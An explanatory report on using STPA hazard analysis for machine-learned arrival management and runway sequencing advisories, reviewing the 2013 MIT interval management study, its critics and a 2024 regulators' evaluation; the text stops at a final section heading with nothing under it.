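# System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) of Machine-Learned Arrival Management and Runway Sequencing Advisories

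## How arrivals are sequenced and how STPA analyses the task

An arrival manager is software that helps air traffic controllers bring aircraft in to land at a busy airport. It predicts when each inbound aircraft will reach the runway, proposes a landing order and a time for each landing, and shows controllers how much each flight must slow down or speed up to meet its time. Controllers need this help whenever more aircraft are due than the runway can take, even if only two are due at the same moment. Some of these tools, most of them still experimental, include a learned component, whose behaviour engineers fitted to past data instead of writing it out as rules.

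System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding in advance how a system could cause an accident. It treats safety as a control problem in which people and machines give commands and get information back, and accidents happen when a command does not suit the situation.

An arrival manager shows a controller an advisory, which suggests a sequence, time, speed or amount of delay. The advisory reaches the aircraft only if the controller turns it into a clearance, the instruction or permission on which a crew acts. The tool can still contribute to harm, because an advisory can be wrong for the current situation even when every computer and person does what the design asks. A search for broken parts will not find this kind of problem.

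### One flight from cruise to runway

*Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty* (Tielrooij, 2022) describes the chain of people who handle a flight to Amsterdam. Most large airports have a similar chain.

Flow managers act first, usually before the aircraft has left the gate. They match demand to the capacity of airports and airspace, a task called traffic flow management. In Europe, the EUROCONTROL Network Manager gives a flight a departure window (20 minutes wide, according to Tielrooij) if its route crosses congested airspace. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control, and its *Section 6. Trajectory-Based Operations (TBO)* lists the equivalents, including ground delay programmes and airspace flow programmes.

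En-route controllers handle the flight through the cruise and most of the descent. They may change its speed, heading, level or route, or put it in a holding pattern. The descent has to start 70 to 120 nautical miles from the airport, 20 to 30 minutes before landing, because a modern airliner glides too well to descend steeply without gaining speed. En-route controllers try to hand the flight over in the right place in the sequence and close to its planned time.

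Approach controllers then merge the streams from different directions into one line towards the runway by assigning headings, speeds and levels, and they set the final spacing. Tower controllers are responsible for the runway. They clear each aircraft to land, or send it around for another attempt if something is in the way.

The sequence manager plans the arrivals and passes the plan to the controllers, but does not speak to pilots. American facilities call this person the traffic management coordinator, and at Schiphol the terminal area supervisor does the job.

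### The arrival manager's cycle

People must choose the runways before the software can sequence arrivals. The airport operator and the control unit normally do this at least 30 minutes before the first landing affected, taking into account the weather and expected demand. The tool then runs a cycle, which it repeats as new data come in.

An arrival manager starts by predicting landing times. A conventional predictor computes the flight forward step by step from the aircraft's position and speed, a wind forecast, and what it has of the crew's and controllers' intentions, such as the filed route, the cruising speed and perhaps some instructions. Each input adds error. Tielrooij attributes a considerable part of the total to wrong assumptions about intent, and wind errors grow with the length of the prediction. Uncertainty drops most at take-off. The predicted time for an aircraft still on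 the ground can have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for a good prediction made in the air 20 minutes out.

Next the tool puts the aircraft in order and works out the gaps between them. Three rules set the gaps:

- Only one aircraft may use the runway at a time, so the one ahead must have landed, slowed and turned off.
- Radar separation in a terminal area is typically 3 nautical miles.
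- Heavier aircraft leave stronger wake turbulence, so a lighter aircraft behind a heavier one needs more room. A medium airliner needs 7 miles behind a "super", the category of the Airbus A380.

All three apply at once, so the largest sets the spacing. A 2025 EUROCONTROL presentation shows final-approach software that works this way, with a marker on the controller's screen showing the distance to leave behind each aircraft.

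Wake gaps depend on which aircraft follows which, so the order changes how many can land. Tielrooij calculates that a runway with equal numbers of heavy and medium aircraft can land 37 an hour if they alternate and 46 if all the mediums land before the heavies. A 30-knot headwind cuts those figures to 31 and 39.

Scheduling is then simple arithmetic. Write P for an aircraft's predicted landing time, S for its scheduled time and g for the gap it needs behind the aircraft ahead. For aircraft number i in the order:

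S(i) = max( P(i), S(i−1) + g )

Aircraft i has to absorb a delay of S(i) − P(i), ignoring the little it can gain by flying faster or taking a shortcut. Suppose a super is predicted to land at 12:00:00 and two mediums at 12:01:00 and 12:02:00, all flying the last miles at 160 knots. At that speed, the seven-mile gap behind the super takes 158 seconds and the three-mile gap between other pairs takes 68. If they land in the predicted order, the landing times are 12:00:00, 12:02:38 and 12:03:45. If the super lands last, the times are 12:01:00, 12:02:08 and 12:03:15. The total delay is about 3 minutes 22 seconds in both cases. The second order finishes half a minute sooner, but the super takes nearly all of the delay.

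The best order depends on what someone has chosen to optimise. Tielrooij argues that an airline should not suffer unfairly for the wake category of its aircraft, even where the optimal sequence would put those aircraft at the back. Frequentis (2023), which supplies arrival managers, describes one that sequences by several optimisation criteria together with demand and capacity.

Controllers then have to delay some flights to meet the schedule. In an example from an explanatory page the FAA published in 2012, one flight keeps its 11:00 arrival and the next two are given 11:05 and 11:10, so en-route controllers delay them by assigning a slower speed or a different altitude. Metering means controlling arrivals so that each crosses a given point at its scheduled time. That point can be the runway or, as in many systems, the entry to the terminal area. Metering to the runway lets each aircraft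 fly an undisturbed descent but requires a larger safety buffer between aircraft, which reduces the number of landings. Metering to an earlier point lets approach controllers tighten the spacing manually.

Controllers see the result on a vertical time line, with a label for each aircraft, usually placed at its scheduled time. The display can also show beside the label how many minutes the aircraft still has to lose or gain. Bunches of traffic are easy to see on the time line, but each label can mark only one time, so it may stay at the scheduled time after the predicted time has changed.

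The last step is to freeze each aircraft's scheduled time. According to the FAA's *NOTICE 7110.698*, the software keeps recalculating this time until the aircraft's predicted time passes a preset freeze horizon, and then automatic rescheduling stops. The FAA's glossary, which Angle of Attack's *Freeze Horizon* reproduces, explains that the controller needs a constant time to plan how to delay the aircraft. The freeze applies only to the software, and a person can still move an aircraft in the schedule by hand.

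The horizon is hard to place because an early freeze locks in an order before the predictions are accurate enough to support it, while a late freeze lets the plan change after controllers have started to act on it. A single runway typically handles 40 to 50 aircraft an hour, so a landing slot is a little longer than a minute, and the 30-second error at 20 minutes out is already a good part of that. European arrival managers nevertheless make their decisions 30 to 40 minutes before landing and rely on controllers to make the aircraft meet the plan.

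### Which steps can be learned

Prediction is the part of the task best suited to machine learning. To order and schedule aircraft, the tool needs each aircraft's landing time, not the path it takes to get there, and Tielrooij points to work by de Leege that used machine learning to predict arrival time directly from an aircraft's initial state. *Machine Learning-Enhanced Aircraft Landing Scheduling under Uncertainties* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to predict a distribution of arrival times for each aircraft, and derives the minimum time between successive landings from these distributions. A conventional optimiser then chooses the landing order by solving a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of places), with the minimum times as constraints. Errors in the learned model's predictions therefore reach the optimiser as constraints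 it must satisfy.

Machine learning is also used to set the spacing between arrivals. Runway occupancy time varies with an aircraft's type and the exit it takes. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Big data analytics help to reduce separation on final approach* describes spacing minima based on occupancy times that researchers learned for each aircraft type from historical data. The researchers tested these minima in a real-time simulation of Zurich. EUROCONTROL's guidance on the same scheme includes machine-learned prediction as an enhanced option.

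*Prediction of Arrival Runway Occupancy Time and Exit Taxiway Using ADS-B Trajectories*, a study with data from 2024 and 2025, reports a mean absolute error of 3.95 seconds for occupancy time and correct exit predictions about four times in five. Even with errors this small, a gap set exactly to the predicted time would be too short for half of all landings if the errors are evenly split between too high and too low. The buffer that people add therefore matters at least as much as the model.

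Machine learning has been applied less to the other steps. One project on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, aims to advise approach controllers on the turn to final approach, using a model trained on surveillance data and radio exchanges between controllers and pilots. Machine learning is rarer for the sequence itself, though a prototype for Alicante uses it to support controllers in sequencing arrivals. Freezing follows a simple rule that stops recalculation once a threshold is passed.

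### The four steps of STPA

The standard manual for STPA is a handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, introduced the underlying accident model, STAMP, in 2004. The super and medium aircraft from the scheduling example can illustrate all four steps of the method.

**Define the purpose.** The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, here death or injury and damage to aircraft. Then they name the hazards. A hazard in STPA is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as two aircraft closer together than the minimum. The designers or operators must be able to control it. Aviation usually defines the term more loosely. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives both definitions. ICAO's own covers any condition or object that could contribute to an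 accident. That would include a thunderstorm, which STPA excludes because designers and operators can't control it. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, here that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

STPA models the control structure as a diagram of who controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Each controller, human or automatic, has a process model, which represents the state of whatever it controls. A person's process model is what they believe about that state.

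**Identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. Take the approach controller's instruction to reduce speed, with the medium following the super:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not slow the medium while it is closing on the super |
| Given | The controller slows the super when the medium is already only 7 miles behind |
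| Mistimed | The controller slows the medium only when the gap has shrunk to 7 miles |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller lets the medium speed up again while the gap is still tight |

The context does the work in each line. "Slow down" is neither safe nor unsafe in itself.

To identify loss scenarios, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe control action. Suppose the arrival manager freezes the sequence late, ten minutes before landing. At twelve minutes it shows a medium aircraft ahead of a super, and the approach controller plans for that order with 3 miles between them. At eleven minutes the software receives new wind data and moves the super ahead of the medium. It correctly widens the gap to 7 miles, then freezes the new sequence. The controller is busy with other traffic and does not look at the time line again. By the time the controller sees the new order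 on radar, the medium is too fast and too close to the super.

Analysts also have to ask why a safe command might have no effect. Here the controller could give the medium aircraft a timely instruction to slow down, but the crew might find that they cannot descend and slow down at the same time.

The swapped pair is an example of an unsafe interaction in which nothing broke. The prediction improved, the schedule obeyed the wake rule, the display was correct, and the controller acted sensibly on what she believed. If the radar feed had dropped out and left the arrival manager with old positions, that would have been a component failure. Traditional methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back through things that went wrong, are good at finding such failures. Leveson and Thomas give a starker example of an unsafe interaction, the Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded, they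 produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software took the signals for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The remedy also differs. For the swapped pair, it might be a constraint that the arrival manager must not reverse the order of two aircraft once the approach controller is planning for them, unless that controller acknowledges the change. A backup radar feed would not help in that case.

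Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Finding more scenarios does not show that it finds the ones that matter. ICAO is more measured, recommending STPA for systems of any complexity but adding that the method does not prescribe how to assess or quantify the risks it identifies. For example, STPA shows that the swapped pair can happen but does not estimate how often.

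### Four hazards

For arrivals, four system states cover most of what can go wrong. Each can end in death, injury or damage to aircraft.

- **H-1: Airborne aircraft violate minimum separation, wake spacing included.** An order or a gap that does not match the real traffic leads here most directly.
- **H-2: An aircraft lands or takes off while the runway is not clear.** Spacing that underestimates runway occupancy pushes towards this, and so does a landing stream with no room for the departures between.
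- **H-3: A sector receives more traffic than its controllers can safely handle.** A sector is the block of airspace that one controller or small team looks after.
- **H-4: An aircraft absorbs delay until its fuel reserve is under threat.**

H-3 is awkward because it uses the word "safely". Leveson and Thomas warn against words like "unsafe" in the statement of a hazard because they make it circular, and "safely" has the same fault. H-3 needs local detail before anyone can test it. Tielrooij's list of what drives controllers' workload is a start: the number of aircraft, crossing and merging routes, moving storms, failed support systems, and how experienced or tired the team is. Some of these factors can be counted, but others can only be judged by a supervisor on the day.

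There is also a trade-off between H-3 and H-4. In principle, fuel is the only limit on how long a single flight can be delayed, but when many flights are waiting, the airspace fills up first. Holding aircraft back to protect the approach controllers burns fuel and loads the en-route sectors, and letting them in has the opposite effects. An arrival manager shifts delay between en-route and approach airspace every time it recalculates, but the cycle described above has no input for the fuel on board, which only the crew can report.

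### The control structure, and where the advisory sits

From top to bottom, the control structure for arrivals looks like this:

| Controller | May command | Main feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Flow managers | Departure times, reroutes, limits on arrivals per hour | Demand forecasts, reports from control units |
| Sequence manager | Runway plan (with the airport), landing rate, changes to the order | Time line, weather, word from controllers |
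| En-route controllers | Speed, heading, level, route, holding | Radar, radio |
| Approach controllers | Speed, heading, level, approach clearance | Radar, radio |
| Tower controllers | Landing and take-off clearances, go-arounds | View of the runway, radar, radio |
| Flight crew | The aircraft and its automation | Instruments, fuel gauges, view outside |

En-route, approach and tower controllers are at the same level of the control structure. None commands the others; each has authority over the aircraft in their own airspace and coordinates with the other controllers. The aircraft is below the crew. Crews generally have to follow a clearance, but they can refuse one when safety requires it. Leveson and Thomas stress that a downward arrow represents authority and does not mean that commands are always obeyed.

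In the control structure, the arrival manager sits outside the direct line of control from controllers to aircraft. It receives radar data, flight plans and wind forecasts, and the sequence manager controls it by setting its runways and landing rate. It sends advisories to the sequence manager and the controllers. These advisories are information rather than commands, and they change a controller's process model of which aircraft is first, how much time an aircraft must lose and whether a gap is big enough. A controller overrides an advisory by acting against it and defers to it by following it without an independent check.

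Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from the power to trigger a response. A high temperature reading can make a controller switch on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. Control requires pursuing a goal with authority over whatever carries it out. The arrival manager fails this test because it has no authority. Unlike a thermometer, though, it does pursue a goal of sorts, since it picks one landing order out of many to minimise delay or some other cost. If air traffic controllers nearly always defer to it, its lack of authority may not matter much.

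Leveson and Thomas think that mistakes about who controls whom rarely change the result, because a flaw missed among the commands reappears as faulty feedback in the fourth step. That seems right as long as the analysts complete the fourth step and ask why the advisory was wrong. They could easily stop at "the controller received incorrect information". A sensible precaution is to ask the four questions about the advisory as well as the clearance: what if it is missing, wrong for the situation, late, or still on the screen when it no longer applies?

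### What exists at the end of 2026

Conventional arrival managers are in daily use around the world. The FAA's version is Time-Based Flow Management. The FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)* describes a schedule based on estimated arrival times, wind forecasts, flight plans and the desired separation.

Most machine-learned arrival managers are still in the laboratory. In July 2026, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij wrote in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that AI for cockpits and air traffic operations rooms was at the research and development stage, at technology readiness levels 1 to 6 on a scale where 9 means proven in service. The Alicante prototype is at levels 5 to 6.

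That statement is now partly out of date. In September the FAA launched SMART, an AI system for traffic flow that leaves final authority to controllers, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). By November it was in use nationwide, according to Broderick's *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (2026). SMART works at the level of flow management, one level above the landing order. In Europe, EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network* describes COAST, a service that gives airports spacing models learned from their own weather and flight records. It is unclear whether any airport relies on those models in live operation.

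No full STPA of a learned arrival manager appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest work is a 2013 STPA of speed advisories for arriving aircraft, which concerns conventional software. Several civil aviation authorities have also worked together to learn STPA and judge how well it suits aviation safety work, as described in a report for the FAA.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys how analysts have applied STPA to systems with learned parts, and demonstrates an extended version, DeepSTPA, on cases that include a learned emergency braking system. Its first criticism is that most studies look at the system only after deployment. For a landing-time predictor, this omits the stage when someone chooses which months of traffic, runways and kinds of weather to include in the training data.

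## A published STPA of speed advisories for arriving aircraft

In September 2013 Cody Fleming, Seth Placke and Nancy Leveson of MIT completed an STPA of interval management, a way of keeping arriving aircraft a chosen distance or time apart by adjusting their speeds. MIT's partnership for systems approaches to safety (PSAS) lists their report as *STPA Analysis of NextGen Interval Management Components*. NextGen is the FAA's programme to modernise American air traffic control. The software they studied had no learned component, but its speed advisories reach an aircraft the way a learned tool's would, so much of what can go wrong is the same.

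The MIT team did the work for the FAA, which wanted to know whether STPA could help with procedures that were still partly in the planning stage. A month later, MIT Lincoln Laboratory published *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) method and results* (2013), by Eric Harkleroad, Adam Vela and James Kuchar. The three reviewers were not on the MIT team. Their review is critical, even though their laboratory had helped manage the study and had a contract with the team, as they disclose.

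### From 43 unsafe actions to several hundred requirements

Interval management comes in two versions. In the ground-based version, a tool shows en-route controllers a speed for an aircraft, which they may issue to meet a spacing goal. In the flight-deck version, the controller clears an aircraft to keep its spacing from another aircraft, onboard equipment calculates the necessary speeds, and the crew fly them. The ground-based version was more mature, so the MIT team could be more specific about it. Their analysis of it covers en-route controllers and pilots, but not the approach controllers' airspace, where the gaps between aircraft are smallest.

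The team found 43 unsafe control actions for the ground-based version. They include failing to give a clearance when two aircraft are on course to lose separation, giving a speed that creates a conflict (a predicted loss of separation), and giving a speed to the wrong aircraft. Another is giving a clearance that was safe when the controller thought of it, but only after the same aircraft, or a different one, has already carried out another instruction. That last case resembles the swapped pair of medium and super, because the controller acts on a situation that no longer exists.

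Nine high-level safety constraints cover the 43 actions. The team expanded each constraint into 30 to 60 requirements, which are narrower statements that a particular person, procedure or piece of equipment has to meet. That makes 270 to 540 requirements in total. MIT Lincoln Laboratory warns that this overstates how many are necessary, since many overlap. However, the study's abstract reports several scenarios and causes missing from the concept of operations, the official document that sets out how interval management should work.

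The nine constraints share the principle that safety comes before spacing goals and efficiency. This principle is uncontroversial and would not help a designer on its own. It becomes useful when it leads to a specific requirement, such as that a controller's display must make conflict alerts more prominent than speed advisories.

### Three requirements worked through

Suppose two airliners are flying the same route at the same level, 8 miles apart and both at 450 knots, in en-route airspace where the minimum separation is 5 miles. The leader is early for its scheduled time, so the tool advises slowing it to 420 knots. This is good advice for the schedule, but the follower now closes at 30 knots, or half a mile a minute, and after six minutes the two aircraft have lost separation.

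Suppose a second pair of aircraft in the same sector is only two minutes from a conflict, but the controller is still working through the speed advisories and hasn't dealt with that pair. The unsafe control action is a missing clearance when current paths lead to a loss of separation, and one cause is that the controller put the schedule first. Reversing that cause gives the MIT team's requirement that controllers deal with an immediate conflict before any downstream demand. The team assigned this requirement to the conflict detection tools and the interface layout as well as to the controllers, so a display that hides the conflict alert under speed advisories violates it even if the controller copes.

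The follower in the first pair may need to lose more time than any flyable speed can achieve. The tool then finds no valid speed and shows none, while the follower keeps closing on the leader. The unsafe action is again a missing clearance, but this time the controller omits it because the tool offers no speed to issue. The corresponding requirement is that controllers must resolve a conflict even when the tool cannot calculate a valid advisory, and that they need not do so with speed. They could turn the follower or change its level. The MIT team assigned this requirement to controllers and to FAA procedures.

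That leaves the original advisory to slow the leader. Passing it on unchanged would be an unsafe control action of the "given" kind, because the speed would create a conflict. Controllers are required to take appropriate action when an advisory is unsafe, which here means rejecting it or slowing the follower too, so responsibility again falls on controllers and procedures.

This is the weakest of the three requirements. "Appropriate action" could be almost anything, and the controller can take it only after recognising that the advisory is unsafe. That is hard because a gap of 8 miles does not look alarming when the advisory appears. A stronger requirement would prohibit the software from displaying a speed that would bring the aircraft too close to any other within, say, the next ten minutes.

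### Clearances that never reach the software

One of the study's constraints is that crews, controllers and the automation must work from consistent information, including the same surveillance data and flight plans. The documents describing interval management indicated that they might not, because the automation would not always receive flight plan changes, vectors (instructions to fly a particular heading) or other clearances.

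Suppose an aircraft is a minute early and the controller vectors it off its route to lose the minute. The tool has no record of the vector, so it still counts the aircraft as a minute early, which would be correct on the original route, and advises a slower speed. If the controller issues that speed, the aircraft loses two minutes instead of one, and the aircraft behind it, which has not been delayed, gets closer.

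The MIT team proposed two remedies: give the automation the updated flight plans and active clearances, and train controllers to recognise and reject advisories that don't fit. MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts the shared data first, following an order of precedence in an American military safety standard:

1. Choose a design that does not have the hazard.
2. Alter the design so that the hazard is less likely or less severe.
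3. Add engineered features that interrupt the accident.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The standard advises against using the last item alone for hazards in its two most severe categories. That reasoning applies well to the vectored aircraft, because giving the software the clearance removes the mismatch for every controller on every shift. With training alone, the mismatch remains and the controller must catch it each time, probably in heavy traffic, when controllers vector most.

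Sharing data with the software also has drawbacks. A clearance that a controller speaks over the radio reaches the software only if someone types it in, or if speech recognition or a data link transmits it. Typing takes up a busy person's time. If the tool receives most vectors but not all, controllers may find it harder to second-guess than a tool that receives none, because they can no longer assume that a vector is missing from its data.

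### Two false beliefs about the advisories

The MIT team also looked at what controllers might wrongly believe about the tool. An en-route controller could think the automation has checked each speed advisory for conflicts. A controller could also take the absence of an advisory to mean an aircraft can keep its current speed. The concept of operations supports neither belief, since it leaves controllers responsible for separation at all times.

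Both beliefs fit the pair of airliners above. A controller who thinks the tool has checked for conflicts will relay the 420-knot speed, and one who thinks that no advisory means no problem will not intervene as the follower closes on the aircraft ahead. In STPA terms, the fault is in the controller's process model. It is unusual because the controller may know exactly where both aircraft are and how fast they are going, and be mistaken only about what the software has done.

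This kind of overreliance can exist from the start or grow as controllers get used to consistently valid advisories. Making the tool more accurate therefore does not fix it and could make it worse, because each good advisory gives controllers another reason not to check the next. The MIT team also lists the opposite mistake, ignoring advisories altogether. Neither the team nor the reviewers measured how much controllers rely on the advisories.

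A fairly simple design change can address the belief about missing advisories. A blank space on the screen could mean that the aircraft is on time, that no valid speed exists, or that the tool lacks the data to calculate one. If the display marked those cases differently, controllers would not have to remember that a blank is ambiguous.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory found a related scenario that the study had missed, in which the information the tool adds to a crowded display could cover something the controller needs to see. The study did require that the tool not interfere with existing systems and procedures, but the reviewers doubted that this requirement was specific enough. For example, a display designer could read it and still place the speed advisory over the altitude.

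### Two safe clearances that conflict later

The flight-deck version gives the aircraft more of the work, which creates a problem that the ground-based version doesn't have in the same form. In the MIT team's example, controllers in two separate facilities each clear an aircraft to achieve a particular spacing. Each clearance is safe on its own, but the two are incompatible when the aircraft later cross paths or merge into one stream.

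Suppose one facility clears an aircraft from the west to follow 8 miles behind its leader, and another facility does the same for an aircraft from the south. Both crews hold their 8 miles exactly. If the two leaders' distances to the merging point differ by only a mile or two, so do the two followers', but each follower's equipment is maintaining spacing from its own leader rather than from the other follower. Neither controller has a false belief about their own traffic, but they don't know about each other's clearances.

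MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes that the same conflict could arise between two sectors of one facility, or within a single sector. The MIT team suggested displaying active clearances across facilities, with accompanying training, or having software check the clearances against each other. Even with automatic checks, controllers would probably remain responsible for issuing safe and consistent clearances. The problem resembles units working from different versions of one landing order, except that here there may be no common plan.

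The study did not cover the inner workings of the aircraft's flight management system or cockpit displays. This gap leaves open several questions that the reviewers list. They ask whether aircraft using different speed-control algorithms could interact badly, and whether aircraft flying under the ground-based and flight-deck versions can share one arrival stream. They also ask what happens if the automation suddenly stops, and how often a speed advisory should update, since there may be both a minimum and a maximum safe update rate.

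### What changes when the tool is learned

Most of these findings depend on where the advisory sits in the control structure, so they apply unchanged to a learned tool. Controllers must still give conflicts priority. They can still wrongly believe that the tool has checked for conflicts, and two facilities can still issue incompatible clearances. But some of the MIT team's requirements assume the software has properties of written rules that a model fitted to data lacks.

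One requirement covers what to do when the tool cannot calculate a valid advisory. A conventional calculation can find no solution, but a learned model normally returns a number for any input, including traffic or weather unlike anything in its training data. The blank space that should alert the controller then never appears. A learned tool therefore needs a separate check that decides when to withhold the output, and the STPA has to cover how that check could go wrong.

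Using a learned model also changes verification. MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests that verifying the algorithms might prevent both conflicting speeds and speeds for the wrong aircraft. Engineers can read a written rule to see whether it could ever produce such a speed, but they mostly have to test a learned model on sample traffic, and the result is only as good as the sample. It may be safer to leave the conflict check in conventional software and apply it to all of the model's output.

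The study's preferred remedy for missing information is to share clearances with the tool, but live clearances would not help a learned predictor unless engineers also trained it on past ones. Controllers vectored many of the flights in its training data, so the landing times include the effect of the vectors even if the model never receives them as an input. Its predictions could then be right on average but wrong for a particular flight.

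The control structure in the ground-based analysis includes controllers and pilots. For a learned tool, it also needs to include the people who choose the training data, decide when to retrain, and release new versions, because a retrained model may behave differently from the one controllers are used to. STPA can still be applied to learned tools. According to the list at MIT PSAS, Ryan Bowers and John Thomas applied it in 2023 to an aircraft controlled by a neural network.

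### The reviewers' criticisms and the replies

MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommended that the FAA use STPA early in the development of new concepts, to supplement rather than replace the existing safety process. It asked for several improvements before any full adoption.

Its most serious criticism of the method is that the last step, getting from causes to requirements, looked ad hoc. The reviewers thought the early steps were repeatable, so that analysts with the same training and the same control structure would find much the same unsafe control actions. They could not say this about the last step. For example, one requirement sets an accuracy of 0.1/0.3 nautical miles for ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their positions. The reviewers could not tell where the figures came from or whether interval management needed them. The team had adapted another requirement, about interference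 between communications, from existing rules for an airborne collision avoidance system. Both requirements may be sensible, but they seem to have come from somebody's prior knowledge, and a different analyst would have written something else.

Two theses partly address this problem. Thomas's doctoral thesis, also from 2013, gives STPA a formal mathematical structure and a method for generating requirements from it. Justin Poh's 2025 thesis, also listed at MIT PSAS, sets out systematic processes for turning STPA results into the control behaviour a system should have, and applies them to air traffic management for urban air mobility. These methods should make the last step more orderly, but it will still need experts, because no procedure can derive an accuracy in miles from a diagram of who controls whom.

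The duplicate requirements arise partly because the four categories of unsafe control action overlap. A clearance given after the conflict has come and gone, for example, could count as either late or not given. The analysts may enter it under both categories, and then every cause and requirement below it appears twice. The reviewers thought this was untidy but did not make the analysis less complete. They worried more about contradictions, where a requirement that prevents a hazard in one scenario causes a different hazard in another. STPA had no step for finding these contradictions.

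Thomas's thesis includes a way to detect conflicts between safety requirements and a system's other functional requirements, and in 2015 he, Placke and Dajiang Suo used formal descriptions of unsafe control actions to look for conflicts among several controllers. However, somebody has to write the unsafe control actions in formal terms first, and the interval management study demonstrated its automated process only on a subset of the analysis. Duplicate requirements can also be useful, because a requirement that recurs under unrelated unsafe actions is probably a good one to implement early. For example, crews read clearances back to the controller, which guards against many different errors.

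The FAA's safety process calls for an estimate of how likely each risk is. STPA provides none, so those several hundred requirements all have the same priority. Fleming, Leveson and Placke (2013), in *Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures*, argue that no such estimate is possible for many human errors. Confusion between two sources of information, for instance, depends on the context and on a working environment that may not have been designed yet. The reviewers are sympathetic, noting that conditional probabilities are hard to work out when several inputs depend on one another, and that even deliberately cautious estimates can be too low.

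That defence works for a procedure on paper but weakens once a tool is running, because someone could then count how often controllers vector an aircraft without the tool receiving the vector, and how often it then issues a bad advisory. In a 2021 thesis, Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo proposed ranking STPA findings by how effective the available mitigations are. This gives designers an order of work, but not the likelihood that the FAA's process calls for.

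The review is less negative about human factors than its list of concerns suggests. Earlier users of STPA had doubted that it could handle what they called cognitively complex errors, such as those people make when supervising automation. The interval management study found such errors, including the two false beliefs. The reviewers complain that it could have found more with a human factors specialist on the team. The MIT analysts were experts in STPA but not in air traffic control, and they had only occasional access to people who were.

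Thomas and Megan France later extended the method's model of the human controller and tested the extension on automated parking systems for cars. They found more complex interactions between driver and automation than analysts usually do. The highly automated designs had 50% more unsafe control actions to prevent than the others, because automation reduced some human errors but introduced new ones and added errors of its own. Although this result comes from cars, it is a reason not to assume that a smarter arrival manager will need less analysis.

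The last criticism, that STPA mixes new requirements with old ones, has the weakest reply. A safety panel reviewing a change wants to know what the change adds. The ADS-B accuracy figure shows the problem again, because ground-based interval management altered nothing in communications, navigation or surveillance. Somebody has to sort the list by hand. In STPA's defence, an old requirement may need another look when a new tool depends on it, since position data good enough for one purpose may be too poor for another. But the criticism is stronger for a learned tool, because every retraining is a change and repeating the sorting each time would be a lot of work.

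### How good the evidence for STPA is

In 2013 the claim that STPA finds more than older methods rested on comparisons like one by Fleming and colleagues. They analysed a procedure that lets aircraft over the ocean climb or descend through the level of another aircraft with less than the normal separation. They found nineteen safety requirements that were missing from two official documents. One concerned an emergency that forces the other aircraft to depart from its flight plan during the manoeuvre. The official analysis had assumed that this aircraft would follow its plan. Fleming and colleagues add that wherever analysts had applied both STPA and traditional techniques to the same real system, STPA took less time and effort.

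The nineteen requirements look like real omissions. However, the exercise has a flaw as a comparison of methods, one that MIT Lincoln Laboratory identified in such work generally. If the STPA analysts can read the earlier analysis before they begin, they need to find only one more thing for STPA to look better, which may not be difficult if the earlier analysis was poor. The Laboratory's reviewers wanted separate teams to analyze the same system from the same information, without any contact, and they had not seen a study like that.

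In 2022, Faisal Jamal and colleagues, including Thomas, published a comparison of STPA with HAZOP, the standard hazard method of the process industries. Independent teams each applied one method to a system with flaws that had already caused trouble in operation, and neither team knew about the flaws. According to the abstract at MIT PSAS, STPA found hazardous behaviour by people and automation that HAZOP missed, and led to recommendations that would have prevented the incidents. This largely answers the objection, although the study covered only one system, from another industry, and one of STPA's leading advocates was an author.

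The reviewers also proposed testing the STPA constraints more directly, by simulating traffic with and without them to see whether they prevent any losses of separation. They were not aware that anyone had done this. The test would be particularly easy to run on an arrival manager. For interval management, the study and the review identify possible causes of accidents but do not show that any given requirement prevents them.

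### What the aviation authorities concluded

The broadest evaluation by regulators came eleven years after the MIT study. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a joint project with specialists from the FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, Brazil's civil aviation agency, ICAO and NASA. About 20 participants came from the FAA.

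The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessments. The organisers then compared the results with problems found in operation that neither the participants nor the original assessors had known about beforehand. This is a better test than searching an old analysis for omissions. The participants found real flaws in design, requirements and human interaction that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. They judged STPA better at exposing assumptions about software and people, and recommended making it part of modern safety assessment.

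Most of them also believed that STPA would have caught the automation and human factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. They formed this view after two well-known crashes, so it deserves less weight than the flaws they found without knowing the answer.

The rest of the evaluation also calls for some caution. Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA. The findings come from surveys of the participants and are not official positions of their agencies. Nobody took STPA through a complete certification project. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, and air traffic control is not among the backgrounds listed. The evaluation is good evidence that regulators can learn STPA and find things with it, but it bears only indirectly on arrival managers.

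Thomas and Van Houdt report that in 2024 FAA staff still lacked enough practical experience with STPA, and that the agency had no guidance for companies that wanted to submit an STPA and no sufficiently specific criteria for judging one. In 2013 MIT Lincoln Laboratory had already asked for a standard curriculum and a standard way of generating requirements. The project's main recommendation was to use STPA on real applications, with mixed FAA and industry teams guided by an experienced facilitator.

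The participants also described an incentive against using STPA. A company that tries it and finds a new weakness in its product has little reason to tell the regulator, because disclosure may lengthen approval and raise questions that a competitor using the older methods would never face.

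## Learned landing-time predictors and the orders they imply

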